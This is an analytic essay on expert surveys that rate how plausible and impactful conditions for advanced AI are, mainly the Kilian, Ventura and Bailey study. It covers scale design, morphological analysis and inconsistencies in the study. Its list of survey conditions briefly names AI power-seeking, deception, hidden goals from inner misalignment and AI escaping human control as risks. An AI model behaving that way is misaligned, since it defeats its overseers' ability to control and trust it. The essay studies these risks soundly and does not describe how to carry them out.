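# Expert surveys that rate the plausibility of conditions for advanced AI: method, scales and limits

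## What these surveys ask, and how that differs from a forecast

The better-known expert surveys on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) ask for a date or a probability, such as the year by which respondents expect machines to match people at most mental work. A smaller group of researchers instead splits the future into separate uncertain aspects, lists a few states that each aspect could take, and has experts rate each state by itself for how plausible it is and how much it would matter. The researchers then use the ratings to put together a handful of scenarios. The fullest published example is *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), who all worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States.

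One item in their questionnaire, under the title "Transition", concerned the speed of change. Respondents read four descriptions, which in substance were these:

- Slow: AI develops incrementally, possibly with an "AI winter" (a stretch in which money and interest dry up), and powerful capabilities take decades or longer.
- Moderate uncontrolled: systems develop rapidly but without a sharp break, over months or years and in less than a decade, and the changes spread faster than people anticipated or can easily manage.
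- Moderate controlled: the pace is much the same, but governments and companies see the change coming, pursue it for competitive advantage and plan some means of control.
- Fast: a system at roughly human level improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

Speed of transition is a *dimension*, meaning one uncertain aspect of the future. Each of the four descriptions is a *condition*, meaning one possible state of that dimension. For each condition, the researchers asked respondents for their "best assessment of the likelihood of the following condition occurring", on a worded scale from highly unlikely to highly likely. They also asked respondents to suppose the condition had occurred and judge its overall impact on society and security.

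Kilian and colleagues then averaged the answers as numbers between 0 and 1. For likelihood, both moderate conditions averaged 0.55, fast 0.45 and slow 0.33. These add up to 1.88, but the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes cannot exceed 1 in total, so the respondents were not dividing probability among the four conditions. Each average is a score for one description, most naturally used to rank it against the others. The impact averages rank the conditions differently, with fast highest at 0.88 and slow lowest at 0.20.

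*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is AI that can do most human cognitive tasks. Researchers word the definition differently from survey to survey, and sometimes within a single survey. In their questionnaire, Kilian and colleagues described a system that can complete most cognitive tasks of a human being, "or a close approximation". In their results, they describe the same item as AI that can complete "a substantive share" of cognitive tasks, a lower standard that a respondent might expect AI to meet years earlier.

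*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people usually describe it by its speed. Strictly, only the "fast" condition above describes a takeoff, because only that one starts from a system at human level. The "slow" condition is about how long powerful AI takes to appear. Someone could reasonably rate both conditions highly if they expect little progress for fifty years, followed by a system that vastly improves itself in a day.

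### Forecast, scenario, plausibility

A *forecast* is a probability or a date that can be scored against what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that some well-defined event happens by the end of 2030. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster would get 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it did not, and lower is better. A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but over a few hundred forecasts it becomes fairly clear whether the events a person puts at 30 percent happen about three times in ten.

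Nobody could score the "Transition" item this way, because it has no deadline and the researchers set no test for whether a change is too fast for society to manage. But the timing item in the same questionnaire includes the condition that somebody develops HLMI before 2040, which would be a forecast if there were an agreed test for HLMI and respondents answered in percent.

A *scenario* is a coherent description of a possible future. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) says that specialists dispute many aspects of scenario planning but not the usefulness of scenarios, and agrees with an earlier writer that every futurist uses them in some form. A scenario can be worth including without being likely. Kilian and colleagues kept one in which a fast takeoff happens inside a closed programme during an arms race. They assessed it as less likely than their other three scenarios but included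 it because its consequences would be greater.

But a scenario is usually required to be *plausible*. According to *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019), writers on scenarios present plausibility as necessary but not sufficient, and have no consensus on what it means or how to apply it. The announcement of Schmidt-Scheele (2020), *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, a book on what makes scenarios plausible to the people who use them, similarly describes the concept as ubiquitous in this work and its foundations as unexplored. The term is used in at least three senses.

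On one reading, a scenario is plausible if it is credible given what people know. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, count a scenario as sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and they treat this as separate from probability, consistency and desirability. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann reaches a similar view in *(Im)Plausibility2*, where he arranges the related terms in order. Time travel is logically possible, since the idea involves no contradiction. A perpetual-motion machine is also logically possible, but it would violate the laws of nature. A hydrogen economy is technically possible, but it is not feasible as long as making the hydrogen takes more energy than people get back from it. Public transport by horse-drawn bus is feasible, since cities once ran on it, but it is not plausible today.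 For Nordmann, a scenario is plausible if it is feasible and also easy enough to imagine that we "should not be terribly surprised" if it came about. Probability enters only at the next step, when someone asks how likely a plausible scenario is, and the answer can be "not very".

"Plausible" can also mean that the parts of a scenario fit together within its imagined world. Nordmann points out that even a wildly imaginative science-fiction novel has to be plausible in this sense, or its readers stop believing in the plot. A scenario can meet this standard without having any prospect of coming true.

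In the third, everyday reading, "plausible" is a mild way of saying "fairly probable". Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of both words, in general English and in scenario planning, and how people have confused them.

The AI experts probably had a mixture of these in mind, mostly the last. When the researchers recruited respondents, they treated "likelihood" and "plausibility" as the same thing, putting one in brackets after the other. Nordmann treats plausibility more or less as a threshold, which a scenario either clears or fails to clear. On a scale from highly unlikely to highly likely, respondents instead give a degree of likelihood, which is hard to tell apart from a rough probability.

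Questions about the future raise another difficulty, which Nordmann calls plausibility squared. Judging whether something is plausible in a future world requires judging both how plausible it is that our world becomes that one and how plausible the event would then be. Suppose a respondent gives human-level AI a 20 percent chance of ever arriving and thinks that, if it does, a fast takeoff is 80 percent likely. Taken literally, the question about "fast" should get an answer near 16 percent, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A respondent who assumes that human-level AI has arrived will answer 80 percent. The impact question avoids this problem by opening with "if", but the likelihood question doesn't specify whether to make that assumption, so two people with identical beliefs could tick opposite ends of the scale.

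Nordmann holds that no foresight method can settle disputes of this kind. He names Delphi surveys in particular, in which experts answer in rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. He proposes that analysts take the future out of the claim. They can treat the imagined world as merely imaginary and ask whether anyone should want it, or they can restate the claim as an extension of something already under way. For fast takeoff, the second approach would mean asking what share of AI research is already done by AI systems and whether that share is growing, which is a narrower question that evidence can help answer.

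In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to human existence. They think nobody can prove or disprove the futures in which AI escapes human control, only assess how plausible they are. They also doubt that argument can narrow these futures to a manageable number of scenarios, which is what Kilian and colleagues set out to do with ratings. The claim about proof seems too sweeping for some conditions in the questionnaire, such as HLMI arriving by 2040, which can be checked when the date comes. It fits much better for conditions about a system's actual goals or who is in control.

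### Planning with and without probabilities

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell kept probabilities out of its scenario planning in the 1970s and 1980s because they require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Planners do not have such a list over a long horizon, because nobody has yet thought of everything that may happen. If they list four outcomes and assign them probabilities that add up to 100 percent, they unintentionally give any other outcome a probability of zero.

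The conditions under the "Transition" item leave gaps and overlap. No condition covers a takeoff lasting three weeks, which falls between "minutes, hours, days" and "months or years". The controlled and uncontrolled versions of the moderate condition could both come true, in different countries. Kilian and colleagues write that their conditions are not mutually exclusive. A forecaster can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of, say, 10 percent. That makes the probabilities add up, but it gives a planner nothing to prepare for, and the survey is mostly meant to help people prepare for the unfamiliar.

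The argument for asking experts for probabilities is that planners have to choose. For example, a ministry might be able to spend 1 billion on an emergency programme that would avert 20 billion of damage in a fast takeoff and be useless otherwise. On expected value, the programme is worth funding only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 5 percent. Experts who call a fast takeoff "plausible" have not told the ministry whether they think the chance is that high. Analysts ordinarily handle such choices by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, which, as Bareis and colleagues note, makes different risks comparable to a degree.

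Nordmann warns against carrying that multiplication over to plausibility, because a large impact does not make up for missing credibility. He grants that an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could possibly produce a black hole that destroys the Earth, but he calls the proposition "simply implausible" and unworthy of sustained discussion. His warning matters for any survey that collects plausibility and impact ratings side by side, since it is tempting to combine the two into a single measure of risk.

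Planners who don't use probabilities can advise the ministry to choose measures that hold up reasonably well in every scenario. Where such measures exist and are cheap, this is good advice, and nobody needs to settle how likely a fast takeoff is. But if a measure would save lives in a fast takeoff and do real harm in a slow one, the ministry has to decide how much weight to give each scenario, and those weights act as probabilities even if nobody writes them down. The earlier decision about which scenarios to leave out involves the same kind of weighting.

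Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, describes how some people put numbers on uncertainties without justification, while others avoid that mistake but neglect relevant possibilities or oversimplify the range of possibilities. A survey with three or four conditions per dimension is open to the second criticism even if nobody reads its ratings as probabilities.

Over the decades the disagreement has produced separate schools. Crawford, drawing on earlier reviews, distinguishes approaches based on plausibility, on preference (what future people want) and on probability. Ramírez and Selin think the choice between plausibility and probability is no longer useful, and argue for combining the two in more varied ways. The AI survey combines them, though perhaps not deliberately. Its aim was to get a broad range of scenarios, as the plausibility school wants, but the question it used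 to get them sounds like a request for a probability.

### The Kilian study in outline

Kilian and colleagues wanted to connect the risks that most worry AI researchers with a range of plausible futures, and to see how the effects on international security would vary between them. When they recruited respondents in 2022, they said the project was not for prediction or forecasting and did not try to add to existing work on forecasting AI. In the paper they call forecasting specific trajectories "untenable". First, they collected the ratings and paired every condition with every other in a matrix, a layout from general morphological analysis (a method that lists all combinations of conditions and removes the inconsistent ones). Second, they removed the pairs that made no sense and averaged the two conditions' ratings in each remaining pair. Third, they treated the conditions as points in a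 network and looked for those with strongly correlated ratings. Fourth, they ran k-means, a clustering algorithm that sorts items with similar values into a number of groups the analysts choose. Fifth, they wrote a scenario for each of four groups, ranging from slow, decentralised development to a fast takeoff under a single developer. Respondents took part only in the first step, where they rated individual conditions rather than finished scenarios.

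## Dividing the future into dimensions and conditions

Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis (GMA) to choose the conditions that experts would rate. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky pioneered this method to study all the relationships in a problem that has many sides and is hard to quantify, according to Tom Ritchey's *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (1998). Ritchey, who worked at Sweden's Defence Research Establishment, later wrote much of the guidance on using GMA. His *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* (2009) describes fifteen years in which Swedish defence researchers extended the method and moved it onto computers.

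*General Morphological Analysis A general method for non-quantified modelling* uses the Swedish bomb shelter programme as a teaching example. Sweden spent large sums on shelters every year during the Cold War. Afterwards, officials had to reconsider what form the programme should take, whether it was still useful and what it should cost. Such questions cannot be answered with a formula, and a decision on one limits the choices on the others.

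The steps are easiest to follow in a small case. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, wanted to know what human technology might look like to a distant astronomer in a thousand years. They began by stating the problem as exactly as they could, then broke it into dimensions. For human institutions, they chose the economy, politics and society. Next they listed the conditions under each:

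- The economy runs on scarcity or has left scarcity behind.
- One person rules, a few rule, all rule or nobody rules.
- Society is hierarchical or distributed.

The dimensions form the columns of a matrix, and the conditions are the entries in each column. A configuration combines one entry from each column, such as a hierarchical society with an economy of scarcity and a few rulers. A consistency check then removes configurations whose conditions contradict each other.

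According to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), analysts repeat these steps in cycles of taking the problem apart and putting it back together. The consistency check also tests whether the concepts are clear (Ritchey, *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, 2015). People cannot tell whether two conditions are compatible if they don't know what the conditions mean, so a group that gets stuck can go back and reword them.

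Kilian and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They added numbers to a model that normally has none, and they surveyed many people on a finished list of conditions instead of using the usual small group. The second change makes vague conditions harder to fix, because rewording one after some respondents have answered makes the earlier answers hard to compare with the later ones.

Many scenario planners use a much simpler method than general morphological analysis (GMA). They pick two uncertainties, give each two extremes and write one story for each of the four combinations. If the uncertainties are the speed of AI progress and the number of developers, the stories are slow progress with one developer, slow progress with many, fast progress with one and fast progress with many. Readers can easily see how the stories were derived, but the two axes don't determine whether governments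 race each other or whether safety techniques work, so the writer has to fill in those details by taste. GMA includes both questions as dimensions in its matrix.

Kilian and colleagues illustrate this contrast with a four-quadrant chart whose axes are impact and likelihood. This chart is a risk matrix, a different tool that sorts events by how much attention they deserve. A rating such as "unlikely but severe" assesses an event but doesn't provide enough detail to write a scenario. The study also ends with four scenarios, but each draws on many more than two dimensions.

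### Counting the combinations

A configuration takes one condition from every dimension, so the number of configurations is the product of the numbers of conditions in each dimension. For the institutions in the study by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, this gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 configurations. A scenario pair takes one condition from each of two dimensions. To count the pairs, multiply the numbers of conditions for every two dimensions and add the results, which gives (2 × 4) + (2 × 2) + (4 × 2) = 20 pairs for the same institutions.

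A matrix this small has more pairs than configurations, but configurations soon outnumber pairs as the matrix grows. A matrix with *n* dimensions of *k* conditions each has *k*ⁿ configurations and *k*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Four dimensions of four conditions therefore give 4⁴ = 256 configurations but only 96 pairs, because there are six ways to choose two dimensions and 16 pairs for each choice.

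The AI study has four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544 configurations. Kilian and colleagues give the same figure, but in a footnote they call these 15 million combinations "scenario pairs", a term they also use for the 256 combinations in the smaller example. There are actually 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions: 96 between four-condition dimensions, 405 between three-condition dimensions, and 480 between a four-condition and a three-condition dimension.

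An analyst who spent one minute on each pair would finish in about 16 hours, while one minute on each configuration would take almost 29 years without a break. This is why analysts check pairs and let a computer discard every configuration that contains a pair they have rejected. The 15 million is the number of futures the matrix could describe. The researchers calculated scores only for pairs, not for whole configurations.

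### The fourteen dimensions

Kilian and colleagues sorted their dimensions into three blocks. The wording of the conditions below is a shortened version of theirs.

| Block | Dimension | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transition | Capability | About as today; moderate; an "ecology" of many interacting systems; artificial general intelligence (AGI), as capable as humans in all domains |
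| | Diffusion | Open to everyone; spread across leading companies in several countries; confined to one laboratory or government programme |
| | Transition | Slow; moderate uncontrolled; moderate controlled; fast |
| | Accelerant | Compute overhang (a new method gets far more out of existing computers); a new insight or design; a simulated or real body, or new data |
| | Paradigm | Current methods are enough; an entirely new approach is necessary; current methods plus something else |
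| | Timeline | Under 20 years; 20 to 40 years; over 40 years |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; corporate monopolies; arms race between governments |
| | Dominant risk | Misuse; failures; structural risks, such as a shifting military balance |
| | Technical safety risk | Misaligned goals; power-seeking; inner misalignment (the system learns a hidden goal that differs from the intended one) |
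| Control | AI safety | Current techniques carry over to advanced systems; new techniques are necessary; every system needs its own |
| | Actor | Coalition of states; one country; company or research institution; individual |
| | Region | United States and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean |
| | International governance | Weak; moderate; strong |
| | Corporate governance | Declining; moderately better; strong |

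These add up to 46 conditions, the same number as in the published ratings and in the survey form that Kilian circulated, *AI Alternative Futures*. The text of the paper gives 47, which can't be right if the number of configurations is, because a fourth condition in one of the three-condition dimensions would raise that number to 20,155,392. An earlier version of the preprint also gave 42 in places. Kilian and colleagues changed 42 to 47 in the last version, which they posted in November 2023, after the journal *Futures* had published the article that August.

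The miscount by one is minor, but there is another discrepancy. The appendix of the last version still lists a fifteenth dimension, "Superintelligence Scenarios", which is missing from both the survey form and the table of ratings. It has three conditions: the internet becomes intelligent as a whole, networked sensors and machines turn into millions of independent agents, or many narrow AI systems merge into one superintelligence.

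The researchers still seem to have kept the extra dimension in their analysis. When they grouped the conditions by how closely their ratings moved together, the results included "ASI 2", "ASI 3" and "Distributed ASI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), which match none of the 46 conditions. They also report that 1,120 scenario pairs remained after they removed the inconsistent ones, but fourteen dimensions have only 981 pairs in total. Fifteen would have 1,119. That is one fewer than the reported number, so the match is not proof, but the pairs they clustered most likely included the extra dimension. It is unclear where its ratings came from.

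### Whether the conditions exclude one another and cover every case

For a configuration to describe one future, the conditions under each dimension must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that exactly one holds. Haqq-Misra and colleagues aimed for complete coverage by making their conditions very abstract. For example, rule by one, by few, by all and by none leave out few possibilities, even over a thousand years. But "rule by few" covers a great many different governments, so a planner learns little from it about any of them.

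Some of the AI dimensions divide the possibilities fairly well. Under "Paradigm", current methods are enough, need something added, or must be replaced, and it is hard to think of a fourth possibility if HLMI is possible at all. Under "Actor", only one developer can be first. "Region" works for the same reason, except that Japan fits two regions, because the definitions count it among the West's close allies and also assign East Asia to "Asia-Pacific".

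"Timeline" should have been the easiest dimension to get right, since years are already in order. The form offered under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years. It also linked to a separate sheet, *Definitions for Conditions*, with different bands and some dates that fit neither set:

| Band | Survey form | Definitions sheet | Last preprint version | Dates in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
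| Early | Under 20 years | Under 20 years: before 2040 | Under 20 years: before 2040 | Before about 2042 |
| Middle | 20 to 40 years | 20 to 50 years: between 2035 and 2070 | 20 to 40 years: between 2035 and 2070 | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Late | Over 40 years | Over 50 years: "before 2040" | Over 40 years | After about 2062 |

The definitions in the last version count HLMI in 2037 as both early and middle, and HLMI in 2065 as both middle and late. A respondent in 2022 who expected it in 45 years would have chosen the late band on the form and the middle band on the sheet. The end date of 2070 probably comes from the older label, because it is much closer to 50 years after 2022 than to 40. Kilian and colleagues seem to have changed the label without changing the dates. None of the bands covers a future in which nobody ever builds HLMI.

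The definition of "over 50 years" as "before 2040" is clearly a copying error, and the last version of the preprint corrects it. The error probably had little effect on the results. Respondents who took the definition literally would have treated the early and late bands as the same event. The average likelihoods for the two bands are almost identical, at 0.42 and 0.43, but the average impacts are 0.78 and 0.34, so most respondents must have followed the label.

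The sheet also defines slow takeoff and both moderate kinds but not fast takeoff, a gap that could have mattered more. To learn what "fast" meant, respondents had only the form, which gives the duration as "hours/days/months". By that wording, the three-week takeoff that the paper's own definitions don't cover counts as fast. But the form also describes the moderate conditions as taking "months to years", so a four-month takeoff would fit both of them as well as fast takeoff.

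In several other dimensions, more than one condition can be true at once. Under "Race dynamics", a few companies could buy up their competitors while governments treat those same companies as military assets. The definition of an arms race refers to governments using top companies as an arm of military power. Under "Accelerant", the definitions of compute overhang and innovation both refer to a new paradigm, so a new paradigm that runs efficiently on existing computers would meet both.

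The two dimensions about risk are harder to judge. Only one risk can be dominant at any moment, but the conditions have no dates, so those under "Dominant risk" may not be exclusive. A respondent who expected misuse to be the main danger for ten years and system failures for the next ten could reasonably call both highly likely.

The definitions sheet describes each technical risk as the most dangerous, which again allows only one at a time. The form omits that wording and lists the risks as goal alignment failure, influence-seeking and deception, and inner alignment failures. One system could show all three, since a hidden goal picked up in training is a misaligned goal and may lead the system to seek power. Respondents who opened the sheet were therefore rating whether each problem would be the most dangerous, while those who used only the form were rating whether it would occur, and the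 researchers averaged both sets of answers together.

Gaps are harder to notice than overlaps because nothing on the page looks wrong. Under "Corporate governance", safety standards can decline or improve but not stay the same. Under "AI safety", either current techniques work, new ones are necessary, or each system needs its own. No condition covers developers failing to find any technique that works, which is the outcome that worries many people in the field most.

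The dimensions also overlap. Haqq-Misra and colleagues, following a guide by Johansen, look for independent dimensions. In the AI study, the definition of AGI under "Capability" includes the ability to improve itself into a superintelligence, and the definition of "fast" under "Transition" includes actually doing so. The definitions sheet even calls the AGI condition the standard hard takeoff scenario. Respondents thus rated much the same event twice, with average likelihoods of 0.51 for AGI and 0.45 for "fast". A dimension that partly repeats another adds millions of configurations to the total without adding many new futures.

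### What splitting a condition does

How a list is divided into categories can affect the answers, even when the categories have no gaps or overlaps. When people divide probability among categories, splitting one changes how much probability it receives in total. Researchers call this partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who reported experiments on it in 2005, explain that people start by giving every category the same probability and then don't adjust far enough toward what they believe.

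Suppose a respondent believes that a slow transition has a 30 percent chance, a moderate one 60 percent and a fast one 10 percent, but gives answers halfway between these beliefs and equal shares. An equal share is 33.3 percent with three conditions. It is 25 percent if the author splits "moderate" into two conditions that the respondent finds equally likely, making four.

| Condition | Belief | Answer with three conditions | Answer with four conditions |
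|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 31.7% | 27.5% |
| Moderate (total) | 60% | 46.7% | 55.0% |
| Fast | 10% | 21.7% | 17.5% |

The total for "moderate" rises by eight points and the other two fall, although the respondent has learned nothing about AI. In this example the four-condition list happens to give the more accurate answers, but it would give less accurate ones for someone who thought a moderate transition unlikely.

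This can't have happened in the same way in the AI study, because respondents rated each condition separately and had no total to divide. If they had divided 100 percent among the conditions in each dimension, the average likelihood would have been 0.25 in dimensions with four conditions and 0.33 in those with three. The averages calculated from the published ratings are 0.51 and 0.55. The comparison is rough because the dimensions also differ in subject, but it suggests that the number of conditions in a dimension had little effect on how people rated each one.

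That protects each rating from the pull toward equal shares. But it makes the effect of splitting larger for anyone who adds up the ratings, since each new condition adds about half a point to the total. The two moderate conditions scored 0.55 each, or 1.10 together. If Kilian and colleagues had written a single moderate condition covering both, consistent respondents would have given it an average of at least 0.55, because a broad event is at least as likely as any part of it. The average could not have reached 1.10, because the scale stops at 1.

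Splitting a condition also affects the matrix before anyone answers. Each condition under "Transition" is paired with each of the 42 conditions outside that dimension. Moderate takeoff is listed twice, so it appears in 84 pairs, while fast takeoff appears in 42. In the full set of configurations, half have a moderate takeoff and a quarter have a fast one. A later finding that moderate takeoffs are common among the combinations would therefore mostly reflect how the researchers wrote the list.

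Comparing single conditions puts narrow ones at a disadvantage to broad ones. "Asia-Pacific" includes China, India, Russia and the Middle East, and it would probably have scored lower if the researchers had limited it to China. So a ranking of conditions partly reflects how broad each one is, and the study has no common standard for breadth.

### Whether overlap matters for exploration

Some participants objected that the conditions were not mutually exclusive. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition by itself, because the researchers would examine the connections between conditions separately. Kilian had acknowledged the difficulty on the form, where he wrote that he had "struggled to define this well" and mainly wanted a continuum of risk and likelihood.

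There is a good argument for letting the conditions overlap. Real futures are mixed, and a list that allowed either corporate monopolies or an arms race, but not both, would exclude one of the more believable combinations. Overlap does no harm if the aim is to find out which developments experts consider worth preparing for, since a government can prepare for an arms race without knowing whether monopolies will come with it. Rating each condition separately also makes gaps in the list less serious than they would be in a forecast, because a respondent who expects none of the listed conditions can rate them all as unlikely.

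This argument works for a list of ratings but not for a morphological matrix, in which each configuration takes exactly one condition from each dimension. None of the 15 million configurations contains both monopolies and an arms race, however likely experts think it is that the two will occur together. In Kilian and colleagues' fast-takeoff scenario, the main safety concerns include both inner misalignment and power-seeking, which belong to the same dimension. The matrix could not have produced this scenario, even though including both conditions makes it more believable.

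Analysts who want to keep the overlaps can turn each overlapping condition into a yes-or-no dimension. "Accelerant" would become three dimensions: whether there is a compute overhang, whether there is a new insight and whether there is a breakthrough in bodies or data. These have eight combinations instead of three, including the case where none of them happens, which the original list left out. Doing the same for "Race dynamics" would give 16 combinations instead of four. These two changes would make the matrix about eleven times larger, but the number of pairs to check would grow far more slowly, and each question to the experts would have a clearer meaning.

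## The scales for likelihood and impact

Kilian and colleagues took their likelihood scale from a guide to risk matrices that Pamela Engert and Zachary Lansdowne wrote in 1999 for the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit* gives each of the scale's five steps a percentage range and a verbal label. Kilian and colleagues kept the ranges but changed the labels.

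| Probability | MITRE's label | Label on the AI survey form | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Very unlikely to occur | Highly unlikely | 5% |
| 11–40% | Unlikely to occur | Somewhat unlikely | 25.5% |
| 41–60% | May occur about half of the time | Even chance to occur | 50.5% |
| 61–90% | Likely to occur | Somewhat likely | 75.5% |
| 91–100% | Very likely to occur | Highly likely | 95.5% |

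The new labels may have changed some answers. A respondent who puts the chance of an arms race at 85 percent belongs in the second-highest step, but its label, "somewhat likely", sounds weak for 85 percent, and the only label above it is "highly likely". The form, *AI Alternative Futures*, lists the percentages separately from the labels, so the percentages could help only respondents who matched the two lists themselves.

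Engert and Lansdowne's scale was meant for project teams. MITRE asks the team for a single percentage for each risk, which needn't be exact as long as the team estimates all its risks consistently. Everyone has to agree before the team moves on, and if they can't, the programme manager decides. The AI experts answered alone and anonymously, without having to agree on what "likely" meant.

MITRE's own page is inconsistent about the words. It also has an eleven-step scale by Paul Garvey, on which "very likely" means 75 to 85 percent, a range that Engert and Lansdowne call "likely". Garvey's scale comes with a note that the probability of a risk event is conditional, meaning the probability of the event *given* that some condition is present. The question about fast takeoff did not specify a condition.

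In an undated version of the questionnaire, *Scenario Mapping*, respondents who rated capability, race dynamics, the developer or its location were supposed to assume that transformational AI will happen or has happened. Speed of transition is not on that list. The version's general timeframe is 2045 to 2100, which, taken literally, rules out HLMI within 20 years of 2022, although *Scenario Mapping* also describes the exercise as "ultimately timeline agnostic".

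The percentages also differ. In *Scenario Mapping*, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent and "likely" 60 to 80 percent, and no step covers anything below 5 or above 95 percent. It is unclear whether answers to this version went into the published averages. If they did, the averages treat an 85 percent chance inconsistently, because it falls in the top step in this version and the second-highest in the other.

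### What the impact ratings measure

Kilian and colleagues developed the impact scale themselves. The five answers on the form are "greatly increase", "somewhat increase", "no effect", "somewhat decrease" and "greatly decrease". The question covers society, technical safety and security together, so a respondent who expects monopolies to improve safety standards but damage democracy must give one answer for both.

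It isn't certain what "greatly increase" refers to. The instructions in *AI Alternative Futures* give two contradictory descriptions of the scale, one running from most dangerous to least and the other from greatly increasing security to greatly decreasing it. Fast takeoff averaged 0.88 and slow takeoff 0.20, so higher numbers evidently mean more danger. But some respondents may have used the scale the other way round, which would have pulled the averages toward the middle.

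Another problem with a scale centred on "no effect" is that opposite answers cancel out. Suppose five of ten respondents think corporate monopolies would greatly increase the danger, and the other five think monopolies would greatly reduce it by ending the race between companies. If the extremes count as 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had answered "no effect". The moderate controlled takeoff has an average impact of 0.50. Read literally, this means that rapid AI development by competing governments and companies would make no difference to anyone's security, which the experts can hardly have meant. They may have disagreed about the direction of the effect, or many of them may have ignored the labels and treated the scale as running from small to large.

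Kilian told respondents to choose their best option or leave the answer at "no effect" if they couldn't tell whether a condition would increase or decrease security. This gave the middle answer a third meaning, uncertainty about the direction of the effect.

*Scenario Mapping* uses another impact scale, from "high positive" to "high negative" for civilisation. If all the conditions in a question were bad, respondents were supposed to choose the most or least bad of the group. Ratings made this way are relative to the other conditions in the question, so comparing them across dimensions makes little sense.

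Any rating of impact is also hard to interpret because it combines a prediction of the outcome with the expert's feelings about it. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) starts from a common definition of risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the outcome would be. He adds a fourth question, how the decision-maker feels about that outcome, and argues that without an answer to it, the scores and colours in a matrix do not represent risk. An AI expert who rates the impact of strong international governance is answering the third and fourth questions together, so two experts can agree on exactly what inspectors would do to AI companies and still give opposite ratings.

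### From ordered labels to numbers

The labels on both scales are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. "Highly likely" is above "somewhat likely", which is above "even chance", but the two steps aren't necessarily equal. To calculate an average, the analyst has to assign numbers to the labels, and the choice of numbers can determine which condition ranks first.

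Suppose eleven experts rate two conditions. For condition A, six answer "highly likely" and five "even chance". For condition B, all eleven answer "somewhat likely". If the analyst codes the labels from 1 to 5, A averages (6 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 11 = 4.09 and B averages 4.00, so A ranks higher. If the analyst instead codes the same answers with the midpoints of MITRE's ranges, A averages (6 × 0.955 + 5 × 0.505) / 11 = 0.7505 and B averages 0.755, so B ranks higher.

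The midpoints hide a lot of uncertainty, although they look more objective because they come from stated percentages. An expert who ticked "somewhat likely" could have meant anything from 61 to 90 percent. B's true average may therefore be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.90, and A's from about 0.68 to 0.82. Because these ranges overlap, the answers don't settle which condition the experts think is more probable. To avoid inventing distances between the answers, an analyst can report the median (the middle answer when all are in order), which is "highly likely" for A and "somewhat likely" for B, or the number of experts who gave each answer.

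Kilian and colleagues do not state in their text how they converted verbal answers into numbers. The averages lie between 0 and 1, which is consistent with both the midpoints and evenly spaced codes of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Dividing codes of 1 to 5 by five is very unlikely for the impact ratings, because the lowest possible score would then be 0.20. Slow takeoff averaged 0.20, so practically every respondent would have had to choose the lowest answer.

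The choice between midpoints and evenly spaced codes matters only for close results. MITRE's ranges have very unequal widths, but their midpoints are almost evenly spaced, so switching from one coding to the other moves no average by more than 0.05. That could reverse a lead of 0.01 but not one of 0.20.

### The ten published ratings

One table in the paper gives average ratings for three of the fourteen dimensions. The ratings include one close result, between early and late HLMI, and one tie.

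| Dimension | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| | Under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| | *Total likelihood* | *1.51* | |
| Diffusion | Multipolar (leading companies in several countries) | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| | Decentralised (open to everyone) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| | Centralised (one laboratory or programme) | 0.38 | 0.75 |
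| | *Total likelihood* | *1.53* | |
| Transition | Moderate uncontrolled | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Moderate controlled | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Fast | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| | Slow | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | *Total likelihood* | *1.88* | |

All three totals are far above 1, the limit for mutually exclusive outcomes. Overlaps between conditions could account for part of the excess, but not for much of it in the timeline total. Overlaps alone would bring that total to 1.51 only if respondents had put about half of their probability on the few years that belong to two bands, such as 2035 to 2039.

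A simpler explanation is that respondents judged each condition separately and often stayed near the middle of the scale. If everyone had ticked "even chance" for every condition, the totals would have been about 1.5 for three conditions and 2.0 for four, which is close to the published figures. Some respondents may also have chosen the middle because they had no idea, not because they believed the chance was 50 percent. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people often say "fifty-fifty" for this reason.

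The differences within a dimension are more informative than the totals. For example, respondents found multipolar diffusion (0.66) clearly more plausible than centralised diffusion (0.38).

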